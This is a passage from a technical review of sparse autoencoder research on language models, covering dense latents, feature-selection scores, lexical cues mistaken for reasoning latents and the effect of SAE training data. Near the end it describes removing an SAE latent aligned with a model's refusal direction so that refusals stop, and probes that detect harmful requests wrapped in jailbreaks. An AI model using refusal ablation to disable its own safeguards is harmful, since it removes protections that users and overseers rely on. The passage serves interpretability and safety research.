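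To test context binding, Sun and colleagues had the model continue a long passage, with or without a push towards one latent of a pair. Another language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to the phrases in the passage that had activated the first latent or to those that had activated the second. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in verdict went in the intended direction. When the judge saw phrases from other passages instead, it answered "unclear" 53–80% of the time, depending on the pair, up from 2–5%. These latents seem to stand for whatever the current passage is about, though the researchers acknowledge that the latents could also represent some abstract property that nobody has named.

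Together, the six classes account for less than half of the dense latents, though the share varies by layer. At layer 25, 20% of the dense latents (21 of them) promote or suppress an initial letter, and another 40% align with the directions linked to entropy.

The share of latents that are dense stays about the same from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The first five layers have brief increases in latents just above the 10% threshold, mostly ones for parts of speech. Dense latents span similar subspaces in layers 0 to 4 and a different shared subspace in layers 10 to 22, and the last few layers differ from both. A contrast set applied to the final layers will therefore include more dense latents than one applied to the middle layers, and many of them will relate to the model's next output rather than the input text.

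### Frequent latents that resist interpretation

The unexplained majority includes some very frequent latents, and other dictionaries have them too. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) lists six "hyperactive" latents, each active on more than 90% of tokens, in SAEs for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. One, active on almost 97%, is described as responding to mentions of climate change. Another, active on 94%, is described as being about accountability and oversight in institutions.

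These descriptions must be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, but the latents may still be meaningful. A language model wrote the descriptions from samples of text that activated each latent, and almost any text activates a hyperactive one. Any information such a latent carries is more likely to be in how strongly it activates than in whether it does. Ronge and colleagues picked these latents as examples and didn't test what causes them, so their work shows that misleading labels exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

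The selection score determines whether a hyperactive latent can rank highly for a task. If a latent is active on 95% of general tokens, its frequency on task text can be at most 5 percentage points higher, so a score based on the increase in frequency would rank it low. A score based on mean activation could still rank it near the top, because a modest change in strength across nearly every token produces a large difference.

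Unreadable latents are easy to overlook when researchers evaluate a whole dictionary. The standard method is to have a language model write an explanation of each latent, use the explanation to predict the latent's activation on new text, and score how well predictions and true values agree. Researchers then average the scores over latents, so that a latent active on half of all tokens counts no more than one active on a token in 100,000. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

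$$\bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here sᵢ is the interpretability score of latent i, and the denominator is L0. The result is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all activations, rather than from the dictionary.

Smith and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an imagined SAE in which most latents each detect one pair of adjacent words and a few dense, unreadable latents reconstruct the rest. Suppose there are 15,950 word-pair latents, each active on 0.02% of tokens with a score of 0.9, and 50 dense latents, each active on 40% with a score of 0.1. The ordinary average score is about 0.90. But about 23 latents are active on a typical token, 20 of them dense, so the average weighted by how often each latent is active is only 0.21.

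Smith and colleagues found that in SAEs on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, more frequent latents were less interpretable at every level of sparsity. Their modified penalty tended to improve the weighted score over a standard JumpReLU SAE, but some latents were still both frequent and interpretable.

However, a low interpretability score is weak evidence against Sun and colleagues' view, because the score measures whether a short description of the text predicts the latent's activations. Their entropy latents would probably score badly because they activate with no clear pattern in the text, yet removing some of them changes the model's predictions. A context-binding latent would also score badly if the explanation had to cover several unrelated passages.

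The opposite error is possible too. Gao and colleagues tried a method that takes less compute, which explains latents with short patterns of tokens and checks only whether each latent is active. Very dense latents were trivial to explain this way, because they are active so often that a pattern matching almost everything is nearly always right.

### One dominant direction and many ways to rebuild it

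A more serious problem with interpreting dense latents individually is that a direction can be real even when the latents that reconstruct it are arbitrary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows this for the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values at a few tokens, often including the first one in the text. These "massive activations" help create attention sinks, tokens that the model attends to largely regardless of their meaning. They also put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied along this direction.

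An SAE could rebuild that direction with one latent that points along it. But two latents that lean away from it on opposite sides work equally well. Let **v** be the dominant direction, **u** a direction at right angles to it, and both of length 1. For any angle θ below 90°, take

$$\mathbf{d}_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

If the activation is a**v** and each latent has the value a/(2 cos θ), the components along **u** cancel and the sum is exactly a**v**. This works for infinitely many choices of θ and **u**, and a TopK SAE's loss is the same for all of them because it measures only reconstruction error. SAEs with different random starting points therefore learn different sets of latents.

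Such latents also look extremely important when a researcher removes them one at a time. Removing one of the pair leaves its partner's sideways part uncancelled, with a squared error of a²/(4 cos²θ). At 75° this is 3.7a², compared with only a² when both are removed. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed just the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction, which reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent.

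Researchers ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions, then checked whether the top 50 had a close match in an SAE trained from a different starting point. In the five worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 had no close match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents drawn at random in GPT-2. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output afterwards, the share with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% across the affected models.

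They also tested the mechanism by adding a penalty on the size of the latents' values. The two leaning latents have a combined value of a/cos θ, which is smallest when both point along **v**, so the penalty should favour aligned latents. On GPT-2, it raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. But the number of partly aligned latents grew from about 65 to 1,307, and these still made up most of the top 50. The penalty seems to make training reach the same solution each time, though that solution is more complicated than the single aligned latent the simple derivation predicts.

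Delisle and Tan ranked latents by the effect of removing them, not by frequency, so their important latents are not the same as dense latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the latents that reconstruct the dominant direction are active almost only on the first token. Gemma-2-2B, which Sun and colleagues used for most of their results, is also one of the least affected models, with a match for 87% of its top 50 latents. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that troublesome latents come from real structure in the activations. Sun and colleagues also allow that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the features inside it, which is close to what Delisle and Tan observe along one direction.

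### Real signals that say nothing about one task

Delisle and Tan also tried to change whether a model prefers "is" or "are" after a subject. They took five latents from the top 50 and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject had the other number. An attempt succeeded only if the model's preference switched, and did not switch in a control where a noun other than the subject had changed. With the original ranking on Pythia-1.4B, a small open research model, no attempt succeeded. After they dropped every latent even slightly aligned with the dominant direction, 31.9% did. The gains were smaller on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, at 9.0% and 4.2%. Gemma-2-2B showed essentially no gain, with about 64% of attempts succeeding either way. In the affected models, then, the latents that mattered most to prediction in general were taking places in the top 50 from latents that could control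 agreement.

Even a dense latent with a clear function can mislead a search for task-specific latents. In the earlier arithmetic example, the prompts are much shorter than the news passages, so latents that track position in the text will activate differently on the two sets. The entropy latents may also differ, because a sum has one right answer while a news sentence can continue in many ways. The model may well use these latents when it adds, and removing them might change its confidence in its answers. But they would probably rank just as high in a search for latents specific to spelling or capital cities, so a researcher would have to compare the effect of removing them across several tasks before calling any of them an arithmetic latent.

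## The case that poorly matched contrast data produce misleading features

The remaining explanation for why common latents rank highly is a poorly matched contrast set. Ma and colleagues argue that many of the latents researchers have linked to reasoning respond to words that usually accompany reasoning, even when no reasoning is going on. If they are right, these latents rank highly because of the choice of texts. Their experiments support much of this, but how much a poor match matters also depends on how researchers score latents and what they want to find out.

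### Selection scores

Five selection scores are common:

- The difference in mean activation is a latent's average value on the task text minus its average value on the background text.
- The difference in activation frequency is the same subtraction, using the share of tokens or texts on which the latent is active.
- The frequency ratio divides one share by the other.
- Cohen's d divides the difference in mean activation by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the latent's values vary within each set.
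- Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a latent's activation reveals about which set a text came from.

Suppose a generic latent is active on 40% of task tokens and 30% of background tokens, and a task-specific latent is active on 2% and 0.02%, respectively. For the scores below, each latent is either on or off, and the two sets of tokens are equal in size.

| Score | Generic latent | Specific latent |
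|---|---|---|
| Difference in frequency | 10 points | 1.98 points |
| Frequency ratio | 1.3 | 100 |
| Cohen's d | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information | 0.008 bits | 0.009 bits |

The frequency difference ranks the generic latent well above the specific one, the ratio ranks the specific one higher by a much larger margin, and the other two scores barely separate them. Cohen's d narrows the gap because a latent that is active 30% or 40% of the time also varies more. The generic latent's standard deviation is 0.47 and the specific latent's is 0.10. The difference in mean activation also depends on how strongly each latent activates. If both are equally strong when active, it ranks them in the same order as the frequency difference. The specific latent would have to be about five times as strong for the two to score equally.

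The ratio is unreliable for rare latents, although it looks like the best choice here. The specific latent should be active about twice in 10,000 background tokens. If it is active four times, its ratio is 50, and if it is never active, the ratio is infinite. One remedy is to add a small constant to both frequencies. Ma and colleagues add 0.01, which would cut the specific latent's ratio from 100 to 2.9 and leave the generic latent's at 1.3. Another attempt at a compromise is rarity weighting, which reduces a latent's score as its background frequency rises.

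The ranking of latents can also change depending on whether activity is counted per token or per chunk. If activations were independent from token to token, the generic latent would be active at least once in practically every 64-token chunk of either set. The specific latent would be active in 73% of task chunks and 1.3% of background chunks, so it would rank first on every score that counts only whether a latent is active. Real activations cluster, which makes the contrast less extreme. A generic latent can still rank highly if the score uses its maximum activation and that tends to be higher in one of the two sets.

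A high score also doesn't guarantee that a latent has much influence on the model. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested several scores for choosing latents to steer with, where steering means adding the latents' directions to a model's activations to change its output. On Gemma-2-2B, they kept the 50 top-ranked latents and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Over 32 draws, some of these mixtures steered the model better than the top 100 did. Liu and colleagues think this is partly because an SAE can split one concept among several latents, some of which are useful but rank low. This supports the claim that rankings miss useful latents in the dictionary, at least for steering.

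### Texts of different lengths

Counting by text instead of by token creates another problem if the task texts are longer than the background texts. Consider a latent that is active on 1% of tokens in both sets and has nothing to do with the task. If its activations are independent, the shares of 64-token and 256-token texts in which it appears are

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%, \qquad 1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 92\%$$

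With long task texts and short background texts, this latent would have a frequency difference of 45 points, more than four times that of the generic latent above.

Dense latents are largely unaffected by this effect because they appear in nearly every text of either length. With these two lengths, the difference in frequency is greatest for latents active on about 0.7% of tokens. The frequency ratio is greatest for the rarest latents, where it approaches 4 because the task texts are four times as long. Mismatched lengths can therefore fill a list with latents that look specific because they are inactive on almost all tokens.

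Taking each latent's maximum over a text has the same problem, because a longer text gives the latent more chances to reach a high value. The simplest solution is to cut both sets into chunks of equal length, as Ma and colleagues did. But their 64-token chunks are only about 50 words long, which leaves little room for a model to try an approach, notice that it fails and go back. A latent that depends on that whole sequence might not stand out in such short chunks.

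### Inserting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues searched for reasoning latents in the usual way, then looked for other explanations of what they found. Their reasoning text came from two collections of questions with worked reasoning, one of 1,000 hard mathematics problems and one of 6,000 questions on many subjects. Their background text came from the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, took each latent's maximum activation over each chunk, and selected the top 100 latents by Cohen's d. They repeated this in 22 configurations, covering six models, several layers and both reasoning collections.

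In the 14 main configurations, the average d of the top 100 was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the candidates' activations did differ between the two kinds of text. But in the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents for the mathematics collection were also in the top 100 for the general one. The overlap would probably be larger if these latents represented reasoning in general rather than responding to each collection's vocabulary and style.

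To test for lexical cues, they first found the single tokens, pairs and triples that activated each candidate most strongly in the reasoning text. They then inserted a few of these into background chunks in eight different ways. For instance, they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or used them to replace existing words. For each candidate, they compared 500 altered chunks with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d, and classified the candidate by the insertion method that had the largest effect. Across the 14 main configurations, which yielded 1,400 candidates, the classes had these shares:

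| Class | Largest effect of an insertion | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues' figure of 45% to 90%, which varies by configuration, combines the first three classes. The first class alone ranges from 23% to 66%. The combined figure may overstate the problem because it includes latents on which the inserted words have only a small effect. An effect of 0.2 raises a latent's average activation by a fifth of a standard deviation, while reasoning text raised it by several times as much. Inserted words with so little effect can't explain why the latent ranked so high.

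Taking the largest of eight effects also raises the number of latents counted as token-driven, because a latent qualifies if it responds to any one of the eight insertion methods. Chance probably explains little of the increase. With 500 chunks on each side, random variation would push a given insertion's effect above 0.2 less than once in a thousand trials, so trying eight methods would produce false positives for fewer than 1% of candidates. In one configuration, putting the words at the very start of the text had the largest effect for about 70% of candidates, so some latents may be reacting to an odd opening as well as to the words themselves.

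Results also varied between models. On the two Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of candidates responded to the inserted words, but only 1% to 8% had a large effect. Llama 3.1 8B was closer to the main results. On the two collections, 67% and 83% of its candidates responded, and 26% and 37% had a large effect. Lexical cues simple enough to insert in a few tokens therefore explain many of the candidates in some models and relatively few in others.

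Ma and colleagues also report how strongly the candidate latents activated in one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics problems. The mean activation was 417 on background text, 550 after the best insertion of a few words, and 558 on reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144. The insertion therefore closed 94% of the gap in the mean but only 36% of the gap in the median. The mean on background text was already about three-quarters of the mean on reasoning text, so on average these latents were far from exclusive to reasoning.

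### Searching for counterexamples

Candidate latents that didn't respond to inserted words might still respond to style or sentence structure. Ma and colleagues therefore tested up to 20 of these latents in each main configuration, 248 in all. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the texts that most strongly activated a latent and asked it to guess what the latent detected. The model then wrote passages that fit the guess but contained no reasoning, as well as paraphrases of the original reasoning.

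A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half of the latent's maximum on the reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if it kept the latent below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early if three of each kind had met these thresholds. It then used the results to judge whether the latent represented reasoning, and concluded that none of the 248 latents did. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "I need to figure out", or to formal openings such as "We are given". Two rounds were enough for about three-quarters of the latents whose number of rounds the paper reports.

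Ma and colleagues counted a latent as a genuine reasoning latent only if it was more active on reasoning than on other text, stayed inactive on other text that only used reasoning phrases, and kept its activation when a paraphrase changed the wording. They acknowledge that this definition is strict, and some of their examples suggest that it was also hard to apply. One passage that counted as free of reasoning explains that hikers who want to cross a mountain pass safely must first follow a steep ridge and then cross the glacier efficiently. A latent for working out which steps lead to a goal should be active on that passage.

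Some paraphrases have a similar flaw. In one original text, the writer notices that Jane has seven stickers and gives four away, and concludes that the problem calls for subtraction. The paraphrase states that the problem requires basic arithmetic and then describes the subtraction. The facts and the calculation are the same, but the writer no longer has to decide what to do next. If a latent represented that decision, it should not activate on the paraphrase.

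Other counterexamples are harder to dismiss. One latent was active both in step-by-step calculations and in instructions for packing plates separately and cups individually. Ma and colleagues concluded that it responded to words for handling things one at a time, which seems a much better description than "reasoning".

A latent could also respond partly to a cue word and partly to the behaviour that the word usually signals. Suppose its value is 50 when the text contains "wait" and 150 when the model actually backtracks. Inserting "wait" would activate it, and a backtracking passage without the usual words might not, so it would probably fail both tests even though it distinguishes real backtracking from an ordinary "wait". Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out such latents, or reasoning spread across many latents. Matched pairs, in which the same word appears with and without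 the behaviour, are better for finding mixed latents.

The background text may also have made genuine reasoning latents harder to find. According to *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the question-and-answer site StackExchange is one of the Pile's main sources, and people reason a good deal there. A latent for reasoning would be active on some of those texts too, which would lower its score. A latent for the particular style of the reasoning collections would not have its score lowered in this way. Ma and colleagues tested candidates from a loosely matched contrast set because other researchers had used similar ones, so their results are evidence about that practice. The results don't show whether a better-matched set would have led to better candidates in the same dictionaries.

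### Why a cue could survive when the behaviour does not

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to represent a cue better than the behaviour it accompanies. They consider an activation with two parts. The cue always points in the same direction and has strength a. The rest varies with the wording and individual reasoning steps, has typical length b, and is spread evenly over m other directions at right angles to one another. The SAE's dictionary contains all these directions.

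With a sparsity penalty λ, the best value for each latent is again its component minus λ/2, or zero if the component is smaller than that. The cue is one large component, so it loses little. The rest consists of m components with a typical size of b/√m, and when m is large, most of them are too small to keep. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length the SAE retains from this part is at most

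$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

If λ is 0.2 and both a and b are 1, the SAE keeps 81% of the cue's squared length regardless of m. It keeps at most 48% of the rest when m is 100, 5.4% when m is 400 and 0.3% when m is 900. TopK SAEs give a similar result because they can keep only a few of the many small components.

This argument does not depend on activation frequency, since the cue and the varying part are present on exactly the same tokens. It therefore gives a reason for SAEs to miss task-specific features that is separate from the effect of rarity on the training loss. If this argument is right, better-matched texts would remove the cue latents from the top of the list but would not reveal a latent for reasoning, because no single latent would carry enough of the reasoning.

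The argument depends on reasoning having no stable direction of its own. If a language model used one direction to represent that its current approach had failed, an SAE could represent that direction as easily as the one for the word "wait". Ma and colleagues assume that the part of the activation beyond the cue varies evenly in all directions. The theorem relies on this assumption, but someone who believes in reasoning latents would dispute it. They present the theorem as motivation for their experiments and say that it doesn't describe how SAEs train.

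### Ranking by ratio doesn't remove the cue

Choosing a score that corrects for background frequency did not fix the problem when Ma and colleagues tried it on layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, using the mathematics problems. When they ranked by frequency ratio instead of Cohen's d, 96 of the top 100 candidates responded to inserted words, up from 90. The other four failed the search for counterexamples. When they ranked by the probability that a random reasoning chunk activates the latent more than a random background chunk does, 95 of the top 100 responded.

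This was a limited test of the ratio because Ma and colleagues first removed every latent with a Cohen's d below 0.3 or a probability below 0.6. If a latent is either on or off and ties count as half, the second condition requires it to be on at least 20 percentage points more often in reasoning chunks than in background chunks. That excludes many rare latents, however large their ratio. The two alternative rankings also produced lists with the same average Cohen's d and the same average probability to three decimal places, which suggests that the choice of score could make little difference after this filtering.

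Still, a more general problem would probably produce the same result without the filters. A ratio favours whatever is much more common in the task text than elsewhere, including particular words. If "wait" made up 0.5% of the tokens in reasoning text and 0.01% of those in web text, a latent for the word would have a ratio of 50 even if it didn't represent backtracking. Correcting for background frequency removes latents that are active everywhere, but separating a word from the behaviour it accompanies requires texts where one occurs without the other.

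### The evidence for reasoning latents

Other researchers think they have found latents that do more than detect words. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. They first compared the words in R1's reasoning with those in reference solutions to the same problems, a better-matched comparison than one between reasoning and web text. From the words that R1 used much more often, they selected ten that seemed to indicate reasoning.

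They then looked for latents active near those words, in a window from two tokens before to three tokens after. Let rᵢ be latent i's share of all latents' mean activation inside these windows, and oᵢ its share everywhere else. The selection score, which they call ReasonScore, is

$$r_i\,H_i^{0.7} - o_i$$

Hᵢ ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the latent responds equally to all ten words. A latent that responds to only one word has an Hᵢ of zero, so it can't rank highly. Latents that are equally active everywhere can't either, because the subtraction cancels out their activation. But any latent that responds to this vocabulary as a group can still score highly.

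Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring latents by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with each one on 500 mathematics problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and 8 lowered it by up to 4%. For further tests, the researchers chose the best nine and one that shortened the model's answers.

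The largest gain came on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where one latent raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is four more correct answers. Another latent raised accuracy on the 500 problems from 93.2% to 95.4%, or 11 more correct answers, but the latents were chosen partly for their performance on those same problems. The effect on length is more convincing, because one latent made the reasoning 14% to 21% longer on all three sets of questions tested.

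Their best evidence is a test of when the latents appear. They trained an SAE on the original Llama model, before that model was trained on R1's outputs, and then continued the SAE's training with the reasoning model, reasoning text or both. None of the 46 latents had a close match in the original SAE. Only 4% had one after training on reasoning text with the original model, and none did after training on general text with the reasoning model. When the SAE's training included both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% had a match.

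A latent that merely detected "wait" should also appear when the original model processes reasoning text, which is full of the word. The results suggest that the latents depend on something the model learned from R1. The model might have learned to backtrack, or only to associate these words with a certain style. But the combined stage also involved two rounds of further SAE training instead of one. Its conditions were also closest to those in which the 46 latents first appeared, so other latents from the same SAE might have matched there too.

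Ma and colleagues tested Galichin and colleagues' SAE. Of its top 100 latents, 77 responded to inserted words when the reasoning text came from mathematics, and 59 did when it came from general questions. The 40 other latents they tested also failed. But Ma and colleagues selected these latents by comparing reasoning text with web text, not by ReasonScore, so we can't tell from these results how many of Galichin and colleagues' 46 latents would pass.

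Steering results from the two groups don't settle the matter. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three candidate latents and describe the changes as minimal or harmful. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Two of those scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steering may have damaged the model's ability to answer at all. If so, the drops are weak evidence about what the latents represent.

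*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports a much clearer effect on AIME problems, where steering a small model related to R1 along SAE directions linked to confidence cut its reflection steps from about 91 to 34 and its backtracking steps from about 36 to 6. With more careful steering, accuracy rose by up to 4.66 percentage points and the model used about 14% fewer tokens. Galichin and colleagues had found gains from latents that mostly made the reasoning longer. Since scores can improve with either more or less reflection, a better score is weak evidence that a latent represents reflection.

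The size of the change in behaviour is better evidence that the directions influence reasoning. But a direction that makes a model write "wait" could lead it to backtrack only because backtracking usually follows that word in its training data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accordingly treats steering a model usefully and describing a latent accurately as separate achievements. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes a stronger claim, citing ReasonScore as direct evidence that sparse features can expose a model's reasoning mechanisms.

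### When the generic difference is the answer

Researchers sometimes use SAEs to find out how two sets of text differ, without a particular task or behaviour in mind. A common stylistic latent may then be what they are looking for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* runs documents written by other models or people through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents. The method counts the documents that activate each latent and ranks the latents by how much this count differs between the two sets.

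The researchers tested the method on film descriptions with known genres and on answers written in known tones. A language model compared the top five latents with the correct description, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For answers in an "organized" tone, one of the top latents was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material.

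The researchers then compared different models' answers to the same prompts. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities more often than nine other models did, by 20 percentage points, and invited further interaction more often, by 46 points. Asking a language model to find such differences directly used two to eight times as many tokens as their method did, and the differences it found were smaller on average.

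The frequency difference is a sensible score for this purpose. In the worked example at the start, if the percentages referred to documents, the generic latent would apply to 100 more texts per 1,000 in one set than in the other, and the specific latent to fewer than 20 more. Someone who wants to know how the sets differ overall would want to see the generic latent first, even though the specific latent's ratio is 75 times as large.

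The same kind of latent can be a finding in one study and an artefact in another. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated on coding problems, "structured thinking" became 19 percentage points more common in its answers. Their example of this opens with phrases like "The problem describes" and "We are given". Ma and colleagues found latents that responded to nearly identical phrases and rejected them as evidence of reasoning. Both conclusions are reasonable, because the phrases do distinguish the two sets of text, and reporting them doesn't require assuming that the model reasons with them.

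Peng and colleagues draw a similar distinction between acting on a concept chosen in advance and discovering one. They point out that simpler methods usually beat SAEs at detecting or steering with a known concept, but SAEs can list candidates nobody had thought of, such as what makes people click on a news headline. A search for "reasoning latents" starts from a known concept, so a latent has to match it. In an open-ended comparison, the researcher can accept any real difference between the texts.

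A poor match can still make an open-ended comparison misleading, especially if it counts how many documents each latent appears in. If one model writes longer answers, many latents will appear in more of its answers by chance. The researchers reduce the risk of bad labels by having a language model check each proposed difference against the texts. But a longer answer is also more likely to contain a joke, a definition or a question to the user, so the check can confirm a difference that would disappear if both models wrote answers of the same length.

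## Whether different training data or objectives recover rarer features

If an SAE lacks task-specific latents because the features they would represent were too rare in its training text, training one on text where those features are common should produce those latents. A training loss that gives rare features more weight should do the same. Researchers have tried both, but a new SAE can also score better just because it fits the new text, without having learned the missing features.

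### Medical text

O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 195,000 medical questions with their answers (roughly 50 million tokens). For the larger model, their dictionaries ranged from about 16,000 latents to about a million. At a given L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google had trained on general text. Replacing the original activations with the medical SAEs' reconstructions also degraded the language model's predictions less.

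Some of this advantage may come from the format of the examples rather than from medical concepts. O'Neill and colleagues put every example into the same format so that their SAEs would need fewer latents for layout. Those SAEs could then learn that format very well, while the Gemma Scope SAEs had never trained on it.

O'Neill and colleagues' analysis of the reconstruction errors is more informative. They fitted a linear map to predict each SAE's error from the original activation. The map predicted more of the error for the Gemma Scope SAEs than for the medical ones. They infer that the general SAEs leave out features that a dictionary could have represented. That supports the learning claim, though it doesn't identify the missing features or show how rare they are.

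O'Neill and colleagues tested how well a language model's explanation of each latent predicted which passages would activate it. They measured this with the F1 score, which is high if the predictions include most of the activating passages and few others. The medical SAE's examples include latents for infectious mononucleosis (1.00), taste (0.94) and the hair cells of the ear (0.91). The Gemma Scope examples include latents for the words "often" and "get" and for the articles "a" and "an".

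But the latent for "get" scored 0.99, higher than the one for taste, so a high score doesn't mean that a latent is specific to medicine. The evidence for specificity therefore has to come from the examples, and two of the ten from the medical SAE are for negation and conjunctions. A third responds to "prolapse" and may only be detecting part of a word. The score comparison also used dictionaries of different sizes, with about 65,000 latents in the medical one and half as many in the Gemma Scope one. The main text doesn't report how often the medical latents activate on general text, so we can't tell how rare they are there.

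### The refusal direction

A cleaner test would keep the language model, the contrast set and the selection score the same and change only the SAE's training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with the small chat model Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. It compared an SAE trained on 400 million tokens of the Pile with one trained on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents.

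Their target was the refusal direction, which earlier research had linked to a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. To find it, they subtracted the average activation at the end of 64 harmless instructions from the average at the end of 64 harmful ones. They then ranked each SAE's latents by the size of the difference in mean activation:

| Rank | SAE trained on conversations | SAE trained on the Pile |
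|---|---|---|
| 1 | End of harmful requests | Often the end of the assistant's response |
| 2 | End of harmful requests, often sexual ones | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| 3 | End of harmless instructions | End of harmless instructions |

The contrast set was the same for both lists, so it can't explain why they differ. Chance might explain some of the difference, since Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each kind of text.

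The conversation SAE also reconstructed the refusal direction from far fewer latents. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the conversation SAE. Removing the conversation SAE's latent direction closest to the refusal direction from the model's activations stopped refusals slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest latent in the Pile SAE was less effective. It was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appeared in the request. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile has plenty of text about harm but few harmful requests, so a latent for such requests would not have been worth including.

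That harm-related latent was the closest match to refusal in the Pile SAE's dictionary, but it did not rank in the top three. Both faults occurred here, since the dictionary lacked a good refusal latent and the ranking put less relevant latents above the best one available.

The training text also mattered more than the version of the language model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile.

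These experiments also show that reconstruction scores give little information about specific features. The Pile SAE and the conversation SAE each explained about 81% of the variance on the kind of text they were trained on and about 75% on the other kind, so neither was better by this measure. A gain in reconstruction on medical text might likewise reflect specialization, with a matching loss on other text.

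### Training on a single task

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) narrowed the training text much further. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ball to", where the right answer is "Anna". They trained some SAEs only on prompts like this and others on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

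The model largely kept its preference for the right name when its activations were replaced with the task SAEs' reconstructions, but not when they were replaced with the general SAEs'. The task SAEs were also better for editing the model's behavior by swapping a few latents, so that it responded as if the prompt had contained a different name.

This agrees with the medical and refusal results, but the comparison is uneven. The basic task SAEs had 1,024 latents, while the general ones had 8,192, of which 20% to 90% were dead or almost never active. Makelov and colleagues did not tune either type exhaustively. They also found that many latents in the general SAEs had a clear meaning for the task, even though those SAEs performed worse.

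SAEs trained only on the task still missed some of the features the model uses for it. One of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, uses both the recipient's name and the giver's. Removing either name from the head's input affects the model's answer by about the same amount. Yet across a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs found latents for up to 85% of recipient names but no more than 10% of giver names.

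The SAEs probably found fewer giver names than recipient names because the recipient directions were slightly longer. When Makelov and colleagues shrank those directions, the SAEs found more of the giver names. Frequency can't explain the difference, because every prompt has one recipient and one giver. This fits the earlier calculation of what a latent saves, which depends on a feature's strength as well as its frequency. Even if narrower text makes all of a task's features equally common, SAEs can still miss the weaker ones.

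The SAEs also wasted latents. Which name comes first has only two possible answers, but the SAEs often split this feature among ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Those latents could have represented some of the missing names.

### Chat data and harmful intent

Smith and colleagues suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B had missed features specific to chat, because those SAEs were trained on ordinary documents formatted as user messages. They therefore trained SAEs on conversations, some from scratch and others by fine-tuning existing SAEs, and tested them on a practical task.

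The task was to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. Many prompts included a jailbreak, wording designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The final test used jailbreaks and datasets that were absent from the training examples. A linear probe, which learns one weight for each entry of the activation, was almost perfect even on this test.

All the ways of training on chat data worked about equally well and did better than the original SAEs, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Classifiers that used several latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but noticeably worse on new ones.

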